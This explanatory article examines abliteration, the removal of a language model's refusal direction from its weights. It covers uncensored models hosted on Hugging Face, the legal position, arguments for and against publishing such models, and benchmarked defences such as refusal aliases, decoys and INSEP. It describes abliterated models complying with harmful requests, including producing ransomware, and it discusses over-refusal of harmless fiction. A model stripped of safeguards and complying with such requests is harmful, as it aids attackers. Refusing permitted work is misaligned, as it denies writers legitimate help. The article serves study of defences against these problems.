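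Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled abliterated or uncensored in July 2026. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the same publisher still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November, which the publisher claimed refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Other publishers were advertising models for cyberattacks, and one said its version had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

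The removal would fit a rule that judges models by their advertised purpose, but the models that remained suggest that Hugging Face applies even that rule inconsistently. GitHub's more explicit standard for AI tools considers a project's context, including how the maintainers configure it, market it and support its users. That standard would distinguish a program for writing gothic novels from one for writing ransomware, even if both ran on the same model. It is harder to apply to weights alone, and a publisher can evade it by choosing a neutral name.

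### What the law requires

Wright reported in September 2026 that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The largest American developers can voluntarily submit new models for a government check before release, but the scheme exempts open-source models. Someone who abliterates a model and publishes it therefore has no federal safety standard to meet.

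Users remain subject to ordinary criminal law. Using a model to commit fraud is illegal with or without refusals in the model, and a licence that permits every use of the software does not make any crime legal.

Sexual material involving minors is the most serious case for people who generate fiction. Abliteration weakens these refusals along with others, so a model may no longer refuse requests for illegal material. Hugging Face bans such content, and ConductAtlas links the ban to section 2256 of title 18 of the US Code, which defines child pornography as visual depictions, including some computer-generated images. The definition does not cover written stories, but American prosecutors can charge them as obscenity. Canada's definition includes written material. Users cannot rely on the defense that the characters are invented or that a model wrote the text.

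### The case for publishing them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an automated abliteration tool, told Stokel-Walker that the edit turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". He believes most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The 10a Labs survey does not show whether he is right, because it classified most applications as ambiguous and did not observe their users.

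Researchers need models they can alter. The experiments that identified the refusal direction could not have been run on a hosted service, and AISI notes that some of its safety research depends on access to weights. This argument supports releasing open weights more strongly than it supports publishing abliterated models, because a laboratory that needs an abliterated model can often make one itself and has no need to publish it.

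Security testers have a more practical reason. They break into systems with the owner's permission, and a model trained to refuse hacking requests may refuse theirs too. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers do. He says defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can inspect software before releasing it, while skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation without AI. He concedes that removing safety training can make open models more useful to attackers than closed ones. His argument also depends on defenders acting quickly, but a hospital with old software may take months to patch a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a day.

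For fiction, the argument is about freedom. An adult who writes a cruel scene at home harms nobody, and most people would find it strange if a word processor refused to type it. Hartford made much the same point about software on his own computer. This is a good argument for letting people edit their own models and write what the law allows. It is a weaker argument for publishing the edited model, because the person who downloads it may not be a writer.

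Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, also stresses the difference between removing a model's safeguards oneself, which he acknowledges determined criminals could do, and offering edited models to everyone. A tool that automates the edit narrows this difference, since people who could once only download an uncensored model can now make one. Woodward accepts that security professionals can also use unrestricted models for defence.

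Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports her view and that of Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like a middle ground between full developer control and almost no restrictions, so that people could adapt a model to their needs without removing all its safeguards.

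## Models that resist abliteration, and other ways to allow adult fiction

Developers can make refusals harder to remove or give people less reason to remove them. Researchers have published several defences against removal since 2024. These defences protect all of a model's refusals, including the unnecessary ones, so a defended model that declines to write a sword fight will probably still decline after someone tries to abliterate it. Fiction writers also need another solution, such as a model that refuses less to begin with or a service that lets adults write what they like.

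### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this makes refusal easy to remove, because a short stock phrase produces a concentrated signal in the activations. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines and gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and their answers to keep the models useful.

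After abliteration, the trained Llama 2 7B still refused 92.7% of 550 harmful questions. An abliterated Llama 2 without the training refused 20.7%.

Some of those refusals may have been incoherent replies. About 11% of the edited model's replies were incoherent, and the judge model sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, so it could have counted a meaningless reply as a refusal. Abliteration also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the model without the training. The researchers conclude that the training had entangled refusal with the model's general abilities. This loss of ability would still discourage anyone who wants an edited model that works well.

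Role-players who dislike preaching would find this defence worse than an ordinary refusal. When the soldier threatens the innkeeper, the model might now introduce the topic of armed robbery, refuse to continue, and explain why robbery is wrong.

### Refusing without the direction

An earlier defence, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), trains the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is missing. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and for some of these requests they removed the refusal direction from the activations, so the model had to learn to refuse by other means. They recomputed the direction every four training steps because the activations change as the model learns.

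With the refusal direction removed, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests after this training, compared with 53.3% without it. In sample replies, the trained model opens in the same cheerful tone as the untrained one but then declines.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models while removing the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. They also trained the models to break off with a refusal when the first 20 to 25 tokens of a reply were already harmful. After this training, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B almost never gave harmful answers when the direction was removed, but Llama 2 7B still did 36.9% of the time.

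The training made Llama 3 worse at conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates replies out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, although ordinary refusal training on the same data had already lowered it to 6.27. The model also scored three points lower on mathematical word problems.

Stronger protection against abliteration made the model refuse more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues varied how often they removed the refusal direction during training. The model refused 20% of harmless test requests when they never removed it, 28.5% at the setting they recommend, and 49.5% when they always removed it.

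A model trained to break off harmful replies could be especially annoying in fiction, because it might stop scenes halfway through, as Character.AI's filter did. Xie and colleagues did not test their method on stories.

### Hiding the direction

Direction-based edits start by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Three methods published in 2026 interfere with that comparison.

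Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with a random substitute, or alias. In the simplest case, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW + ar̂ᵀW,

where a is the alias. The first two terms are the abliteration edit itself, and the third writes the same amount along a instead. In the three-number example, the column (2, 6, 1) has a component of 6 along r̂. If a is (0, 0, 0.5), the column becomes (−1.6, 1.2, 1) + (0, 0, 3), or (−1.6, 1.2, 4). Later layers would not recognise the alias, so Truong also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream to make them respond roughly as before.

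Truong measured the result with a refusal score, which is not a percentage and is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. After abliteration, Llama 3 8B scored 2.16 points higher with the aliases than without them, and Gemma 2 9B scored 14.70 points higher. The larger gain does not mean that Gemma was safer. Abliteration still partly worked on the defended Gemma, lowering its score from 7.20 to −1.31. The defence also reduced Gemma's score on mathematical word problems from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

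In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) plant a false signal and leave the real refusal signal in place. They change a few little-used neurons so that these write strongly in a direction unrelated to refusal when the model receives a harmful request. Someone who compares the activations then finds mostly the decoy, and removing it leaves most refusals intact. Harmful answers stayed below 10% in all six model families they studied in detail. Each run takes about two minutes on one data-centre graphics card, so even a small developer could afford it.

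Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, shrink the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They measure it along the refusal direction as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average components for harmful and harmless requests and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. In the earlier example the averages were 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances are 1, d = 25/2 = 12.5. If training moves the averages to 4.4 and 3.4, d falls to 0.5 and the two groups largely overlap.

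If training erased every difference between the groups, the model could no longer tell which requests to refuse. Brugere and colleagues therefore also train the model to repeat its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. The model then has to base its refusals on another feature of the activations that removing the direction does not affect. At each step, a program picks the requests that are easiest to tell apart, and the training concentrates on those.

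### How well the defences work

The table shows the results of removing the refusal direction from models with and without each defence. The last column gives the MMLU score before and after adding the defence, with no attack.

| Defence | Model | Measure | Without defence | With defence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer refusals | Llama 2 7B | Requests refused | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5 → 46.4 |
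| Longer refusals | Qwen2.5 3B | Requests refused | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6 → 65.0 |
| Longer refusals | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Requests refused | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9 → 59.6 |
| Training without the direction (2024) | Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers | 53.3% | 10.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Training without the direction (2024) | Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 85.6% | 21.1% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
| Training without the direction (2024) | Gemma 7B | Harmful answers | 92.8% | 18.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 |
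| Random removal (2025) | Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers | 92.5% | 0.2% | 63.8 → 63.6 |
| Random removal (2025) | Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 90.4% | 36.9% | 46.4 → 46.8 |
| Random removal (2025) | Gemma 7B | Harmful answers | 78.9% | 0.0% | 50.2 → 50.9 |
| Refusal aliases | Llama 3 8B | Refusal score | 5.69 | 7.85 | 69.1 → 68.8 |
| Refusal aliases | Gemma 2 9B | Refusal score | −16.01 | −1.31 | 74.1 → 69.3 |
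| Decoys | Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers | 85.1% | 1.8% | 68.1 → 66.8 |
| INSEP | Qwen2.5 7B | Harm score, 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 78.2 → 78.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Undefended Llama 3 8B has three different rates of harmful answers, 53.3%, 92.5% and 85.1%, because each group used its own requests and judges. Side effects also vary between tests. The 2024 paper reported that its trained Llama 3 answered 97.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but a published version of the same defence answered only 60.4% when Muhamed and colleagues tested it.

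Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest comparison under common conditions, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each defended model a combined score:

score = (1 − harm) × behaviour × knowledge.

Here harm is the average over the attacks, and knowledge is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps. Behaviour is the lowest of three shares: coherent replies, replies that address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. A model that writes incoherently or refuses everything therefore scores badly even if it never produces anything harmful.

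INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. The 2024 training method and the refusal aliases scored 0.39 and 0.38, worse than no defence. The Qwen2.5 7B model with aliases rarely gave harmful answers under attack, but only about half its replies were coherent or addressed the question. Defences built against one kind of edit have failed against others.

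These scores may overstate INSEP's lead. Its inventors designed the comparison and ran the rival methods at their published settings, and a search for better settings raised some scores by up to 0.32. The attack prompts also largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts. The decoy method came out too late to be included.

Even a defence that fully blocked abliteration would have gaps. Brugere, Muhamed and Xie all leave fine-tuning out of their tests, though hobbyists used it to remove refusals before abliteration existed. A defence also cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public, as Truong notes of the aliases, which a developer has to add before the first release. Role-players and criminals can keep using the undefended models they already have, and takedowns rarely remove every copy.

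### Removing only the unnecessary refusals

Most people who write violent fiction don't need a model that will also write malware. They would be satisfied with one that doesn't refuse harmless requests, and the work on decoys is some evidence that developers can build one.

The decoys had made Llama 3 8B slightly too cautious. It answered 91.6% of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 94.8%. Muhamed and colleagues computed a direction from harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and removed that direction from the weights. The model then answered 99.2% of the prompts, more than the original did, and still complied with only 0.4% of harmful requests. This method uses the same arithmetic as abliteration, but it removes different refusals because the direction is computed from different requests.

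Surgical, another method of this sort, removes a single direction to reduce false refusals. In Truong's tests, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 42% in Llama 3 8B and from 2% to 44% in Gemma 2 9B. Truong was testing it as a defence against abliteration, which was not its purpose, and a more careful setup might have led to a smaller increase.

The risk probably depends on how similar the model's over-refusal direction is to its refusal direction. If their cosine similarity is c, removing the over-refusal direction from a vector along the refusal direction leaves a fraction 1 − c² of that vector's refusal component. This fraction is 75% at c = 0.5 but only 19% at c = 0.9, where the model loses most of its real refusals along with the false ones. The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad's group found in Gemma 2 would leave room for a selective edit, though the group did not measure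 this particular pair.

Developers can also use ordinary training to limit unnecessary refusals. Xie and colleagues added 500 examples from two collections designed to test over-refusal, and they consider high-quality examples like these crucial.

These tests use short, separate questions. Nobody has reported whether a model that passes them will also write a scene in which a soldier draws his knife on the fortieth turn of a story. Developers could build a similar collection from scenes that models wrongly refuse, including each scene's character card and earlier turns.

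Reducing over-refusal first requires deciding which scenes are wrongly refused. A stabbing in a crime novel is an easy case. Explicit sex between adult characters is legal to write, but a developer may not want its model to write it, and by that standard the refusal is correct. A large minority of fiction requests are sexually explicit, and reducing over-refusal helps those writers only if the developer also changes its policy.

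### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Abliteration adds no knowledge, as FailSpy noticed with Phi-3. A developer could deliberately remove, say, instructions for making nerve agents from the training data so that abliteration couldn't reveal them.

Suppose an abliterated model agrees to every harmful request and succeeds at 12% of them, and that filtering its training data would cut this to 1%. The filtered model would still agree to every request but would rarely give useful help, and this protection wouldn't depend on refusals that someone can remove.

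There are few published tests of filtering against abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment with several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety measures into its initial training. The version with all the measures kept the most refusals after abliteration. This result is only about refusals, and the versions differed in more than one measure, so it doesn't show how much filtering alone would limit a model that no longer refuses.

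One defence mentioned in the same paper lets refusals be removed but makes the model give false answers to most hazardous requests. This would hinder a would-be poisoner and would hardly matter to a novelist, since a fictional poison doesn't have to work in reality. But a user who didn't know about the defence might trust a false answer, and false safety information could be dangerous.

Filtering suits rare technical knowledge that has few other uses. It suits hacking less well, because much of the knowledge needed to repair a flaw in a program also helps someone exploit it. Fraud and harassment require little special knowledge, and a swindler can use any model able to write a convincing letter from a worried grandson. A user can also paste missing information into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine.

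For fiction, what developers filter from the training data matters more than the method. A model can write a murder mystery just as well without having seen a recipe for a toxin. But if developers also remove violent and erotic stories, the model will write those scenes badly, even if abliteration stops it from refusing. Models may already have seen too few well-written villains to learn from.

### Adult fiction on hosted services

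A company that keeps its weights private can choose which kinds of content its model may write and which it must refuse. It could allow erotica for adults and still block malware, and customers could not abliterate the model.

OpenAI has come closest to promising adult fiction on a general chatbot, but it had not delivered it by late 2026. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, was fairly permissive in early 2025. According to thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes a passage that treats only sexual content involving minors as prohibited. ChatGPT itself was stricter. In late 2025, a user on OpenAI's community forum complained, "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No", and asked for an adult mode with age checks.

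Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced such a mode in October 2025. The company planned to release it in December, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it in March without setting a new date, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. Some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission, and some investors saw a large risk to the company's reputation for little gain. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats.

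Engineers also found it technically hard to get explicit writing reliably from models they had trained to avoid it. When they trained the models on data with sexual content, the models also produced unwanted scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

OpenAI also planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking identity documents, but in its tests the error rate was about 10%. If that rate were the same for minors and adults, about one minor in ten would get access to explicit content and about one adult in ten would be locked out.

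In September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). In August, OpenAI had introduced a version for teenagers that avoids romantic language and automatically enrols anyone it identifies as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The non-profit Common Sense Media tested this version and found that its protections were not working as promised, according to an October report by Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026). If OpenAI cannot reliably protect the teenagers it has identified, it will struggle to persuade regulators that it can keep teenagers out of an adult mode.

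Adults who want explicit fiction from a hosted service can already get it from other providers that are more permissive. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with xAI's Grok, which is known for a "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions. Venice.ai also offers a role-play model. A permissive service does not necessarily check ages well or write good stories.

### What role-players would still lack

The table compares how the three alternatives handle the four complaints, as well as privacy and misuse. The first two columns apply when the user downloads the model and runs it at home.

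| | Less over-refusal | Filtered training data | Adult mode on a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused scenes | Fixes those the developer considers acceptable | No direct effect | Fixes those the provider allows |
| Preaching | Possibly less, but untested | No effect | Depends on the provider |
| Weak villains | Little effect | Worse if the filter removes dark fiction | Little effect |
| Changes without warning | None | None | Still possible |
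| Privacy | Stories can stay at home | Stories can stay at home | Provider receives the stories and may check identity |
| Misuse | Keeps refusals until someone edits them out | Limits technical help even after an edit | Provider can filter requests and ban users |

These approaches help least with the complaint that villains are feeble. Jun's group developed a method that addresses this directly by giving more weight to the immoral parts of a character's profile. It could work alongside any of these approaches if the user or provider can adjust the model's internal scores.

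Hosted services deal with misuse best, but they cannot guarantee that adult features will last. OpenAI quickly changed its mind about its adult mode before launch, and Replika changed its mind after launch. Someone who has spent months on one story has little reason to depend on a feature that lawsuits, investors or a new policy could end.

Better age checks also make privacy worse. An identity document is more reliable than guessing age from behaviour, but it can connect a legal name to an account full of erotic stories. A separate company could check the document and tell the service only that the user is an adult. The service would still receive every scene, and the user would have to trust its promise not to keep copies.

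An open-weight developer could combine several of these measures by leaving the most dangerous technical material out of the training data, training the model to write violent and erotic scenes between adults, and using something like INSEP to protect the remaining refusals. Role-players could then keep a private, unchanging copy and would have much less reason to abliterate it. No one has tested this combination in a published model. The developer also cannot check the age of the person who runs the downloaded file, which a hosted service can at least try to do, so a model that writes erotica for adults will also write it for a fifteen-year-old.
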